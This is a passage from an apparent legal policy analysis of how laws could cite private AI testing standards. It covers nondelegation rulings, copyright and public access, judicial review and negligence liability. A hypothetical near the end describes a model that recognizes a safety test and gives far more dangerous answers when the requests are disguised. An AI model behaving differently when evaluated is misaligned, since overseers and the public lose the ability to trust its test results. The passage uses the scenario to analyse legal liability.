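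Interim guidance is by far the fastest option, and the agency remains responsible for it. But an agency that can add a test in three months can also remove one that quickly, and political pressure could rush its decision, as it did when FASB changed fair-value accounting in three weeks in 2009. Even an expert agency would need time to try out a new test, since METR takes at least one to two weeks just to run its time horizon tests on a single model. A reasonable compromise would let the agency act immediately, require it to publish its reasons, and end the guidance after a year unless the agency had confirmed it through the full process.

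A test could expire when models reach a certain result instead of on a fixed date. METR warns that its tasks are not reliable for horizons above 16 hours, and a standard could include a similar limit for each test it names. If a law had cited ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and required a replacement once any model passed 50 percent on the standard setup, the agency would have had to start looking for one by November. A three-year expiry would have kept the old test in force until March 2029. The law would have to keep the old test in force until the new one was ready, because otherwise Larkfield could escape testing by building a model that scored 51 percent.

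## Court rulings on giving lawmaking power to private bodies

Dynamic reference updates the law faster than static reference because no official has to act, but in the United States this also exposes it to legal challenge. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* explains that the private nondelegation doctrine restricts private actors' ability to exercise the powers of Congress. Courts have developed the doctrine in disputes over coal, phone bills and horse racing, and no known ruling applies it to an AI law.

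### Coal producers and a phone subsidy

In 1935 Congress tried to stabilize the coal industry by letting most of it set terms for the rest. If companies producing more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with unions representing more than half of the miners, the agreement bound every company that had joined the industry's code. Companies that did not join paid ten times as much tax on their coal. James Carter, the president of a coal company, sued to stop his firm from joining.

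In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called giving lawmaking power to private parties "delegation in its most obnoxious form". It objected that the rulemakers were private and that they had a stake in the result. For example, a large producer might vote for a rule mainly because its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow it.

Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that still drew on coal companies' knowledge of the industry but no longer let them make the final decision. Boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers worked under the commission's authority and the commission set the prices.

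The doctrine then played little part in Supreme Court rulings for decades, until *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). Phone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, and a private company helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) calculate how much they owe. The Court upheld this arrangement 6–3. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget, according to the Federalist Society's summary, and can revise the company's figures before they take effect. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* describes the company's role as giving non-binding advice.

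In this case, the Court considered the FCC to be in charge even though, under the agency's rules, the published figures count as approved if it does nothing for 14 days. But the private company was forecasting revenues and costs, which the Court described as arithmetic, while a committee that decides how many dangerous answers an AI model may give is making policy. Private bodies may propose policy, as the coal boards of 1937 did, but a court may want better evidence that an official actually considered the proposals.

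One justice doubts that the private nondelegation doctrine exists in its own right, according to a law firm's summary, HWG's *Supreme Court Rules That Universal Service Fund Satisfies Non-Delegation Test, Is Constitutional* (2025). Even if the other justices agreed, challengers could still rely on the Court's due process objection to self-interested regulators in *Carter Coal*.

### The horseracing cases

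The closest modern test of private rule-writing under agency review comes from thoroughbred racing. In 2020 Congress established the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit, to write national rules on doping and racetrack safety that would replace differing state rules. Five of its nine directors come from outside the industry and four from inside. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) publishes each proposed rule for comment and then approves or rejects it.

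Under the original law, the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's view. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighboring states, struck the law down because a private body had the final say over the rules. Congress amended the law the next month, giving the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules.

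All three appeals courts that have considered the amended law agreed that it fixed the problem with rulemaking. The Authority still drafts the rules, but the FTC can now change one simply because it disagrees. The courts were divided over enforcement, where the Authority and its contractor can investigate people, demand documents, search barns and impose fines. The Sixth Circuit upheld this part of the law in 2023 and the Eighth Circuit did so in 2024, but the Fifth Circuit held it unconstitutional in 2024. On June 30, 2025, three days after its ruling on the phone subsidy, the Supreme Court vacated all three decisions and told the courts to reconsider.

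Two of these courts have since reached the same results. The Sixth Circuit upheld the whole law in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (December 2025). Anyone the Authority punishes can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the FTC, which may consider the case afresh and can suspend the penalty in the meantime. The FTC can also write rules limiting how the Authority investigates. Because the challengers attacked the law on its face, they had to show that it could never operate constitutionally, and the Sixth Circuit could easily imagine cases in which it would. If a camera caught a jockey whipping a horse too much, for example, the only real question would be the penalty, which the FTC could review.

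Writing for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Duncan (2026) answered that review after enforcement comes too late. By then the Authority may already have searched someone's property and taken away their livelihood, because an appeal does not automatically suspend a penalty. He described a veterinarian who left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. Private investigators searched the trailer, and the Authority fined him $5,000 and banned him for 14 months. The FTC declined to hear his appeal. Duncan also compared the law to a city that lets car enthusiasts pull over speeding drivers and write tickets, where most people would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit even if the police reviewed the tickets later.

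The Fifth Circuit's argument is strongest on the Authority's power to sue, because the Authority can ask a court for an injunction without consulting the FTC, and the FTC does not review that decision afterward. But the Sixth Circuit points out that the Authority has never used this power. The two courts disagree mainly about whether to strike down a power because Congress gave it to a private body or to wait until that body misuses it.

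The dispute is probably going back to the Supreme Court. Oklahoma and its allies filed a petition in May 2026. The docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026) shows that in July the Court gave the other side until August 28 to respond. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) reported that month that the Authority would also seek review, that the Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled again, and that the Fifth Circuit had put its decision on hold.

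These rulings suggest that a frontier AI law should separate the power to write rules from the power to enforce them. A private body can draft binding tests if an agency can reject them on policy grounds. Letting the same body search Larkfield's offices or fine the company is much riskier. The independent verification organizations in the July FRONTIER Act look fairly safe because they would assess developers and give opinions, while the government would impose the fines. That could change if a later bill let an assessor block a release on its own.

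NERC's position also looks fairly safe, even though FERC can't rewrite its standards. FERC can reject a standard on its merits, which the FTC originally could not do with a horseracing rule. FERC can also investigate and penalize companies itself, and a NERC penalty can't take effect until at least 31 days after NERC notifies FERC.

The racing challengers also argued, citing *Carter Coal*, that people in the industry were regulating their competitors. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument because the law bars anyone with a financial interest in the horses it covers, along with their employees and close relatives, from the board and from the independent seats on its committees. The challengers offered little evidence of a conflict beyond the members' biographies. A committee of AI developers would be much harder to defend against this argument. If Oxbow and Tarn sent engineers to write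 a test that Larkfield had to pass, the conflict of interest would be clear because the engineers would work for Larkfield's competitors.

### Most recent editions in state courts

The frontier AI laws now in force or about to take effect in the United States are state laws. The federal Constitution's guarantee of due process binds state legislatures, but its separation of powers does not. In 1928 the Supreme Court relied on due process to strike down a Seattle ordinance that let neighbors veto a home for the elderly poor. Beyond due process, states apply their own constitutions, and their courts have disagreed about whether a clause very much like "Standard 100, as amended" is constitutional.

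The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes a guide that doctors use to rate how badly an injury has impaired someone, and many states use it to set injured workers' compensation. In 1996, Pennsylvania's legislature told doctors to use "the most recent edition". A worker who had been totally disabled for 104 weeks could be examined, and a rating under 50 percent could move the worker to partial disability, for which benefits end after 500 weeks.

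Mary Ann Protz hurt her knee at work in 2007. According to Midpage's *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board*, a doctor using the sixth edition of the AMA's impairment guides rated her 10 percent impaired, and her employer asked to reclassify her. The fourth edition was current when the law passed, and the AMA had since changed the test twice without a vote in the legislature. Protz might well have scored under 50 percent on the fourth edition too, but her lawyers challenged the AMA's power to write the test at all.

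She won in 2017. WorkCompWriter's *Pennsylvania High Court Strikes Down Use of “Most Recent” AMA Guides* (2017) explains that the Pennsylvania Supreme Court relied on the state constitution, which gives all legislative power to the General Assembly. Under Pennsylvania's test, the legislature must make the basic policy choices itself and set standards that restrain whoever fills in the details. Nothing in the law restrained the AMA, which could have made its ratings much stricter or more generous, or revised them every year. The lower court had complained that legislators approved later editions in advance "without review", and the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (2016) repeated that phrase in another worker's case.

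New Mexico's highest court had upheld nearly the same words in 1996. WorkCompWriter's *The AMA Is on Another Collision Course With Protz* (2020) quotes the court's reasoning that legislators can't practically write medical standards, and that many states adopt private organizations' standards into law even when the organizations revise them periodically. Baer (2017), dissenting in Pennsylvania's *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board*, cited that ruling. Oklahoma's court upheld a "current edition" clause in 2018, but WorkCompWriter (2018) argues that the conflict with Pennsylvania is mostly superficial. The sixth edition had been out for years when Oklahoma passed its law, so its legislators could at least have read the text their courts later applied.

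Federal law has a similar clause for some claims by dockworkers. LexisNexis (2021) reports that the Benefits Review Board, a tribunal in the Labor Department, upheld the clause despite the Pennsylvania ruling because Congress knew that the AMA would keep revising its guide. This reasoning is weak. Congress can know that somebody else will change the law without controlling the change, and it also knew about the coal producers' power in 1935.

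The better defense of these clauses is that the AMA writes its guide for doctors everywhere and gains little from whether a Pennsylvania school district pays Protz. Courts that accept dynamic references often stress that the standard serves a purpose independent of the statute. This defense would only partly fit Standard 100. Developers may have written it for their customers, but the law citing it would apply to them, and once that law took effect they would know that every edit changed their own legal duties.

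Protz's victory also shows that a legislature that uses a dynamic reference risks losing more than the reference itself. The court struck down the entire section on impairment ratings, even though the law had a severability clause, which asks courts to save whatever they can. Pennsylvania had no impairment rating system for the next 16 months, until the legislature passed a new one in October 2018 that cites the sixth edition's second printing of April 2009. The exact citation has proved useful because the AMA has since begun updating the sixth edition online. AI developers and testers also revise their tests online, so a frontier law that cited only "the 2026 edition" might leave a court to decide which month's version it meant.

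### California, New York and Illinois

California's courts are among the more permissive about such delegation. The leading case, *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), concerned a proposal in the city of Alhambra to pay its firefighters at least the average of what Los Angeles city and county paid theirs. Those governments' future pay decisions would therefore change Alhambra's law. The California Supreme Court allowed it because the basic policy, to match nearby pay, was Alhambra's own. Under California's rule, the legislature must settle the fundamental questions and provide safeguards against abuse, and courts step in only if it abdicates completely.

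The court found a safeguard in Los Angeles's own incentives: the city had to pay its firefighters the wages it set, so it was no more likely than Alhambra to be extravagant. This reasoning would weaken the case for a dynamic reference to Standard 100. Developers on the committee would also have to follow the standard they wrote, but that gives them a reason to make it too lax, and the people a lax standard would harm don't sit on the committee. Review by a state agency could provide the safeguard instead.

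When a California statute cites a specific legal text without a date, courts generally take it to mean the text as it stood when the statute passed. They would probably treat an undated citation of Standard 100 the same way, so they would not have to decide the constitutional question.

Article III, section 16 of New York's constitution directly restricts incorporation by forbidding any act to make an "existing law" part of itself "except by inserting it in such act". Courts read this in light of its purpose, which is to stop legislators from voting for provisions they haven't seen, rather than literally, which would make legislators reprint every law they cite. They let statutes refer to other laws for procedures or details, but in 1935 the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, struck down a law that turned federal industry codes into state law by reference.

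A private standard isn't obviously an "existing law", so section 16 may not apply to Standard 100. A challenger would argue that section 16's purpose applies even more strongly to a private standard, since legislators are less likely to have read it than a statute. New York could avoid the dispute by printing the standard in the act, as California did with the boiler code, though the standards body might object on copyright grounds.

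The larger obstacle in New York is the general rule against delegating legislative power, which the state's courts have applied to private bodies in another horseracing case. The state had let the Jockey Club, a private association, decide who could own and train racehorses. Jules Fink, an owner who was refused a license, sued, and in *Fink v. Cole* (1951) the Court of Appeals held that the state couldn't give the club this power. In 1970 the same court upheld New York City's rent stabilization law, under which an association of landlords drafted a code that needed a city agency's approval. As in the coal cases, the private role was upheld where a government agency had to approve the result.

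Illinois courts ask whether the legislature has identified who and what is subject to regulation, the harm the law is meant to prevent, and the means available to prevent it. The Illinois Supreme Court set out this test in 1977, in a case about a state official's power to write a standard fire insurance policy. A frontier AI statute could easily meet the test formally by naming large developers, catastrophic risk and model testing. But the court wrote the test for public officials filling in the details of a law, and it is awkward to apply to a private committee.

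In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down part of a program that let a foundation set up by cotton growers charge other growers for killing boll weevils. The Sixth Circuit cites the decision as an example of state limits on delegating power to private bodies that resemble the federal limits. The Texas court listed eight factors, including whether a public agency reviews the private body's actions, whether the people affected are represented, whether the body has a financial interest, and whether it can punish anyone. The first three of these would count against a committee of AI developers with no agency above it, though its technical expertise, another of the eight factors, would count in its favor.

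These rulings do not threaten the clauses on standards in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The clauses only require developers to describe what they do about standards, so a committee that changed its standard would not change anyone's duty. A developer that must obey the framework it writes is in a sense writing law, but only for itself, whereas the companies in *Carter Coal* regulated their unwilling competitors.

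### Vagueness and the duty to describe

If California amended SB 53 so that Larkfield had to "comply with industry-consensus best practices", Larkfield's lawyers would have a second constitutional argument, that the phrase is too vague to obey. Due process requires a law to be clear enough that people know what it forbids and officials don't enforce it according to their own preferences.

In *Connally v. General Construction* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made contractors on public projects pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the area. Contractors there paid a range of wages, and the law didn't specify which was current or how far the area extended. The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" has the same defects. If four of six leading developers run the Standard 100 tests, that might be a consensus or only a majority. "Industry" might mean those six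 companies or every business that sells AI. Tarn could change Larkfield's legal duty by dropping a test, and Larkfield might not hear about it for months.

The challenge might fail. The Oklahoma law carried criminal penalties, and courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses, which can hire lawyers and ask regulators for guidance. Courts have also upheld workplace safety rules that measure an employer against what a reasonable person in the industry would do. That test works best in an industry with settled practices. Frontier developers still disagree about which tests are worth running, so each side's expert witness could describe a different best practice.

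A duty to describe avoids most of this trouble because Larkfield only has to report its own conduct. It can explain which documents it treats as standards and what it does with them. The required level of detail remains somewhat uncertain. If Larkfield wrote a single sentence, the Attorney General could call the framework incomplete, but Larkfield could quickly fix that omission.

Disclosure requirements carry their own constitutional risk, however, because the First Amendment limits when a state can make a company speak. In 2024 the federal appeals court for California and other western states sided with X, the social media company, against a state law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the reports would likely force companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A description of how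 Larkfield tests for biological weapons is much closer to an ordinary factual disclosure about a product, which states have more freedom to require. Making Larkfield explain why it rejected an industry standard would be riskier for the state because the explanation would involve more opinion.

### The Meroni doctrine in Europe

The European counterpart is a 1958 case brought by Meroni, an Italian steel company. The High Authority, the forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidize imported scrap. Meroni challenged its bill and won. The EU's top court held that an institution can't delegate more power than it has, or free the delegate from duties that would bind the institution itself, such as giving reasons. An institution can delegate only "clearly defined executive powers" whose use is open to strict review,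 and not wide discretion, which would let the delegate make policy.

In 2014 the court relaxed this limit somewhat by upholding an EU financial agency's power to ban short selling in emergencies. The legislature had set detailed conditions for a ban, and courts could review any ban the agency imposed. Because the agency was a public body, the ruling gives only limited support for delegating power to private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC.

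Lawyers dispute whether Meroni covers harmonised standards. Defenders of the system argue that the Commission hasn't delegated anything, since the standards are voluntary and have no special legal effect until the Commission publishes a reference to them. Critics reply that a company that doesn't follow a standard has to prove its compliance from scratch, and that accepted standards become part of EU law. They also point out that the Commission can refuse to list a standard but can't rewrite it. Both sides can cite an adviser to the court, who in 2016 described the arrangement as a "controlled" delegation to a private body.

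The critics' case is stronger for AI than for most products. When a committee sets the thickness of a toaster's insulation, engineers can check its answer against measurements that hardly anyone disputes. The AI Act requires things like an appropriate level of accuracy, and a committee that turns this into a number decides how many mistakes the public has to accept. That decision looks a lot like the discretion that Meroni forbids.

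The Commission's best defense is that it actually controls the outcome, as it did when it judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act. This defense would weaken if the Commission listed standards with little scrutiny to make up for the delays.

### Four clauses for Standard 100

Under these tests, the outcome is fairly clear for three of the four clauses in the table. All four clauses are invented, and the last column is a prediction, because no court has ruled on a similar clause in an AI law.

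| Clause | Who makes later changes | Likely result in US courts |
|---|---|---|
| "Shall test each model under Standard 100, 2026 edition" | The legislature | Safe |
| "Shall test each model under Standard 100, as amended" | The committee | At serious risk, depending on the state |
| "Shall test each model under the latest edition of Standard 100 that the Department has approved" | The Department | Safe if the Department can reject an edition on policy grounds |
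| "Shall describe whether and how it uses Standard 100" | Nobody, because the duty to describe stays the same | Safe from a delegation challenge, with some risk under the First Amendment |

The static clause is safe because the legislature chose a text that already existed. Even the Pennsylvania court that ruled for Protz accepted that legislators may adopt existing private standards as their own. The only doubt comes from New York's section 16. If the committee later reinterpreted the 2026 edition, as ASME's volunteers did with the boiler code in the Hydrolevel case, a court would not have to follow that interpretation.

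Larkfield would have a good case against the dynamic clause, particularly if it had refused to join the consortium. Its competitors could rewrite its legal duties by a vote it had no part in, which is close to the facts of *Carter Coal*. A court that followed New Mexico might still uphold the clause on the ground that legislators can't write model tests themselves. If Larkfield won, it might have no duty to test at all. A legislature could prevent that by adding that the 2026 edition applies if a court strikes down the words "as amended".

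The third clause follows the coal law of 1937 and the amended horseracing law. How legally safe it is depends on details that the table leaves out. If the Department had to approve any edition consistent with the statute, the clause would repeat the flaw the Fifth Circuit found in 2022. If each edition took effect after 60 days unless the Department objected, the state could cite the phone subsidy case, in which silence counted as approval. Larkfield would answer that the FCC was approving forecasts, while the Department would be letting a committee of Larkfield's rivals make policy by default. Requiring the Department to publish a signed decision with reasons would remove most of that argument, but would delay each edition by perhaps a few months.

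The fourth clause would survive the delegation challenge even if the committee rewrote Standard 100 every week.

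## Court rulings on public access, legal challenge and liability

A statute that cites the 2026 edition of Standard 100 would probably survive a delegation challenge, but the consortium that wrote the standard could still charge $400 for a copy. Someone who found a useless test in the standard might have no way to get the test removed. If a model passed that test and then helped someone hurt people, the developer would cite the result in its own defense. Courts have dealt with versions of all three problems, mostly in cases about buildings, toys, cigarettes and tugboats.

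### Free access in the United States

American courts have held since the nineteenth century that nobody can own the law, but they have had more difficulty with privately owned texts that later became law.

In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), the Fifth Circuit ruled 9 to 6 for Peter Veeck, who had posted the building codes of two small north Texas towns on his website. Both towns had adopted the private organization's model code, which Veeck bought and put online as the towns' law. The court held that the code entered the public domain as the law of those towns, although the organization kept its copyright in the code as a model. But the majority distinguished towns that enact a whole code from laws that only refer to an outside standard, so the ruling does not clearly cover incorporation by reference.

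The Supreme Court came close to the question in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020). Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that posts legal materials online, had copied Georgia's official annotated code, including notes that a private publisher had prepared for a state commission. The Court ruled 5 to 4 against Georgia, holding that legislators can't hold copyright in what they produce as legislators. It based the decision on who the author was, not on whether the notes were binding. The ruling would help readers if a state legislature wrote its own model tests, but a private consortium wrote Standard 100.

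The most relevant ruling is *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. ASTM and two other standards bodies had sued the nonprofit for posting standards that federal regulations incorporated. The court held that the posting was fair use, the exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission. The nonprofit wasn't selling the texts, and people needed them to know the law. The standards bodies also had little evidence of lost sales, even though the texts had been online for years. One reason may be that engineers buy the newest edition, while a federal rule often cites an older one. The court did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law.

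Fair use protects people who copy a standard, but it does not require the standards body to offer a free copy. If the body does not offer one, free access depends on volunteers copying and sharing the standard.

At an earlier stage of the case, in 2018, the D.C. Circuit suggested that the argument for free copying depends on a standard's legal force, and is strongest when people must follow the standard to obey the law and weaker when it only helps them understand the law. On that reasoning, SB 53's duty to describe an approach to standards would not give anyone the right to post Standard 100. If Larkfield promised in its framework to run the Standard 100 tests, California could enforce the promise, but the public might still have to pay $400 to read the tests.

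UpCodes, a startup that sells subscriptions to architects and builders, is testing whether businesses can rely on fair use too. It posts building codes along with ASTM standards that the codes cite. ASTM sued, and in October 2024 a federal judge in Philadelphia refused to order the standards taken down while the case continued, because he thought UpCodes would probably win on fair use. ASTM appealed to the Third Circuit. In a separate New York case, a judge accepted in 2020 that anyone can post a building code as a state enacted it, but left open whether UpCodes had also copied parts that no state had enacted.

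The Philadelphia case matters for AI because the city's law reaches ASTM's standards indirectly, through a building code that cites them. AI standards also cite one another. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, relies on definitions in another ISO standard, so readers of a law that incorporated the first might have to buy both.

Congress could settle the question with the Pro Codes Act, which would let a standards body keep its copyright in a standard that a law incorporates if it posted the text online for anyone to read for free. A researcher who wanted to download the Standard 100 tests and run them on her own models would still need permission or a fair use argument. In July 2024 the bill won a majority in the House but fell just short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

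### Who pays if the text is free

Standards bodies reply that sales pay for the staff who run their committees. Without that income, they would have to charge members more or ask companies for donations, and either would favor the companies that already dominate the committees.

The argument that free access would deprive standards bodies of needed sales revenue is serious in construction, where many thousands of builders, architects and inspectors buy the same code, but it is weak for frontier AI, where there would be few buyers. Suppose Standard 100 costs $3 million a year to maintain. At $400 a copy, the consortium would have to sell 7,500 copies a year to cover that cost. If developers, their auditors and some interested lawyers bought 100 copies in total, sales would bring in $40,000, or a little over 1 percent of the cost. Other funding would already be covering the rest, so giving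 the standard away would hardly change the consortium's finances.

Many of the documents that frontier developers cite are free, including NIST's framework and the EU code of practice. ISO charges about 200 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001, but it can sell that standard to any company that uses AI.

The consortium would have a better reason to keep its 1,000 test requests about biological weapons private. If it published them, developers might train on them, deliberately or not, and the results would become unreliable. Some of the requests could also be dangerous to publish. But the consortium could still publish the standard's limit, scoring method and rules for running the test, so that outsiders could judge whether 5 dangerous answers in 1,000 was a sensible limit.

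### Free access in Europe

In 2018 Public.Resource.Org and an Irish nonprofit, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' copyright. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should have granted access, because harmonised standards are part of EU law and the public has an overriding interest in being able to read the law. The court did not decide whether standards can be copyrighted, though its adviser on the case had argued that harmonised standards should not be.

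This ruling goes further than American fair use because it covers standards that create only a presumption of conformity. EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, should be open to the same kind of request. But the ruling applies to requests for documents the Commission holds, and it doesn't stop standards bodies from charging everyone else.

In December 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose texts form the basis of many European standards, sued the European Commission in the EU's General Court over its decision to release some of those standards.

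### Challenging a bad standard in Europe

The principle that harmonised standards are part of EU law comes from a dispute between James Elliott Construction and Irish Asphalt, which had supplied it with crushed rock. Elliott built a youth center in Dublin, and its floors and ceilings cracked because the rock beneath the building contained pyrite, which swells. Elliott spent more than €1.5 million on repairs, then sued Irish Asphalt. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for such rock.

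In *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), the Court of Justice agreed to interpret a standard. A private body had written it, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published the reference that gave it legal effect. A national court that is unsure what EN 18286 requires can therefore ask the Court of Justice. However, the ruling did not establish that the Court of Justice can annul a standard for being badly written.

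The Commission's decision to list a standard or keep it listed is a clearer target for legal challenge. National governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard. Germany objected that standards for products such as wood flooring and sports surfaces were incomplete. The Commission kept them listed, and Germany's challenge failed in the General Court in 2019 and on appeal in 2020. A consumer group would find such a challenge even harder, because it would first have to show that the listing directly concerned it or persuade a national court to refer the question.

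The public has one further argument, from a case about cigarettes. EU law limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke and requires laboratories to measure them using ISO methods. A machine draws smoke through the cigarette's filter, which has tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. Smokers cover some of the holes with their lips and fingers, so they inhale more of these substances than the machine measures. Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, a Dutch foundation against youth smoking, wanted the authorities to use a more realistic method and withdraw cigarettes that failed it from the market.

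In 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the EU law and did not accept that the tobacco industry's part in writing the ISO methods made the law invalid. Because the EU had never published those methods in its Official Journal, the court held that they do not bind the general public. It held that they do bind manufacturers, who can get them through their national standards bodies. It sent the case back for the Dutch court to assess the measurements without treating the ISO methods as binding on the foundation.

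The cigarette test has the defect that Larkfield's engineers found in Standard 100, which is that the product does better in the test than in use. If EU law cited Standard 100 without publishing it, Larkfield would have to run the tests, but a group representing the public could argue in court that passing them proved little.

### Challenging a bad standard in the United States

In the United States, a challenger normally sues the agency that adopted the standard. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means the agency ignored important evidence or failed to explain its choice. Suppose an agency made Standard 100 mandatory after several commenters showed that models recognize one of its tests. If the agency never responded, a court would probably send the rule back to the agency. If the agency replied that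 the test still caught less sophisticated models and that no better test existed, the court would probably uphold the rule, even if the judges thought the test was weak.

This kind of review lets a judge examine a public official's reasons, which European review of a harmonised standard does only indirectly. But it has two large gaps. It doesn't apply to a legislature, so nobody could ask a court to decide whether Congress had chosen a good standard. It can also leave weak old rules in place, as it did in 1992, when a court threw out OSHA's stricter chemical limits and the 1971 limits stayed in force.

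A challenge can also fail because it is filed too late. For infant products such as bath seats, Congress provided that a revised industry standard becomes binding automatically unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission finds that the revision does not improve safety. Lisa Milice, a mother, challenged the bath seat rule because she would have had to pay ASTM to read it. In 2021 the D.C. Circuit dismissed her case as untimely, without deciding whether a binding safety rule can be available only for a fee.

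Most challenges to federal rules must start within six years, but in 2024 the Supreme Court held that this period begins when the rule first injures the challenger. An AI company founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a standard that an agency had adopted in 2027.

A developer that challenged the rule could easily show an injury, because it would have to pay for the tests. Someone who thought the tests were too lax would have to show that the rule harmed her in particular, and a slightly higher risk of a catastrophe that would affect everyone is often not enough. Judicial review is therefore much better at removing standards that are too strict than ones that are too weak.

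### Industry custom as evidence of care

People who can't challenge a weak standard in advance may still be able to sue a company after it harms them. The company will usually answer that it did what everyone else in its industry does.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the federal appeals court in New York held a tug owner liable for the loss of two coal barges because its tugs lacked working radios, even though most tug owners didn't supply them. The tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when two of the barges sank in a gale that radio forecasts had warned of. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful new devices, and that courts must decide in the end what care requires.

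In American negligence law, industry custom is ordinarily evidence of what a careful company would do, but not proof. It can also help the injured person, because a company that ignores a common precaution has to explain why. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* quotes a South Carolina court that called industry standards "often highly probative" on the question of care, in a case about a girl who broke her leg on a school playground. Medicine is the main exception, since courts generally judge doctors by what other competent doctors do.

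Fryc also writes that courts are already using frameworks like NIST's to define reasonable care in AI cases, but the negligence decisions the article cites involve a school and a cruise line, and neither applies an AI framework. The claim is reasonable as a prediction, since nothing about AI would stop a judge from treating NIST's framework the way other judges have treated playground guidelines. Following the framework would not necessarily decide a case, however. NIST leaves each organization to set its own risk tolerance, so a plaintiff could accept that Larkfield had followed the framework perfectly and still argue that it had tolerated too much risk.

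An injured person may instead claim under strict liability that a product was defective. That claim depends on how safe the product was, not on how careful its maker was. Most states let juries hear about industry standards in these cases too, but Pennsylvania does not. Its courts refused to let a scaffold maker tell a jury that its scaffold met industry standards, because a whole industry can sell defective scaffolds.

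Following a standard helps a company avoid punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct, but the protection weakens if the company knew about the danger. Fryc lists three cases in which this protection failed or could have failed. In one, *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), a baby died when the front seat of a minivan collapsed backward onto him in a crash. The seat met the federal standard and was similar to other carmakers' seats, but the company had known for years that its seats could collapse, and one of its safety teams had warned about them. The Tennessee Supreme Court upheld more than $13 million in punitive damages. In *General Motors v. Moseley* (1994), a Georgia court ordered a new trial for other reasons but accepted that a jury could award punitive damages over a fuel tank that met federal standards.

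### How a safe harbor changes the rule

A legislature can override *The T.J. Hooper* by statute. If Congress had passed a law in 1927 protecting tug owners who equipped their boats in the customary way, the owner would have won, and the court would not have had to decide whether tugs needed radios.

Ohio has a law of this kind for data breaches. A company that reasonably conforms to NIST's cybersecurity framework, or to one of several others, has a defense against claims that its poor security caused the breach. After a framework is revised, the company has a year to catch up, so the law combines a safe harbor with a delayed dynamic reference. According to Fryc, bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would similarly protect AI developers from product liability suits if they tested their systems "consistent with industry best practices" and sent the state attorney general information about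 the risks they had found. Those bills leave "best practices" undefined, so a court would have to determine what the industry's practices were before deciding whether a developer was protected. A New York bill, by contrast, would let the attorney general name additional acceptable standards.

Supporters of safe harbors argue that jurors judge precautions with hindsight, and that companies adopt standards sooner if they get something in return. These are good arguments for a modest safe harbor that cites a demanding standard, but they are much weaker if the companies it protects also wrote the standard.

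European law gives standards less power in private disputes. In *James Elliott*, the Court of Justice also held that the presumption attached to the harmonised standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the supplier had sold Elliott usable rock. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software including AI, applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Under it, courts consider safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, and a manufacturer is not liable if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect. Because harmonised standards are voluntary, a developer that followed a bad one probably could not use that defense.

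### A developer that knew the test was inadequate

Suppose Larkfield gives up its own tests and adopts Standard 100, which allows 5 dangerous answers per 1,000 requests. Its new model gives 3 and passes. But Larkfield's engineers know that models can recognize the test, so they disguise the same requests as ordinary work, and the model gives 60. The engineers write a memo to their managers with three estimates:

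- Fixing the problem would cost $4 million, including the cost of delaying the release.
- The fix would cut the chance that the model contributes to a serious attack from 3 percent to 1 percent.
- Such an attack would do about $400 million of harm.

Larkfield releases the model without the fix. A criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients who were injured as a result sue.

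In a later decision about another barge, Hand suggested that a company is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Larkfield's fix would have prevented an expected (0.03 − 0.01) × $400 million = $8 million of harm for $4 million, so skipping it was careless. If the fix had cost $20 million, skipping it would not have been careless under the formula, but a jury does not have to follow it and might dislike a company that had put a price on the patients' injuries.

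The patients would still have to prove that the fix would probably have stopped this attack. Larkfield would also argue that the criminal was to blame, but that argument is weak because the test existed to keep criminals from getting such help.

The memo's effect depends on what the legislature has written about Standard 100.

| Legal rule | Effect of passing Standard 100 | Effect of the memo |
|---|---|---|
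| Ordinary negligence | It is evidence that Larkfield was careful. | It is stronger evidence that Larkfield was not, and could support punitive damages. |
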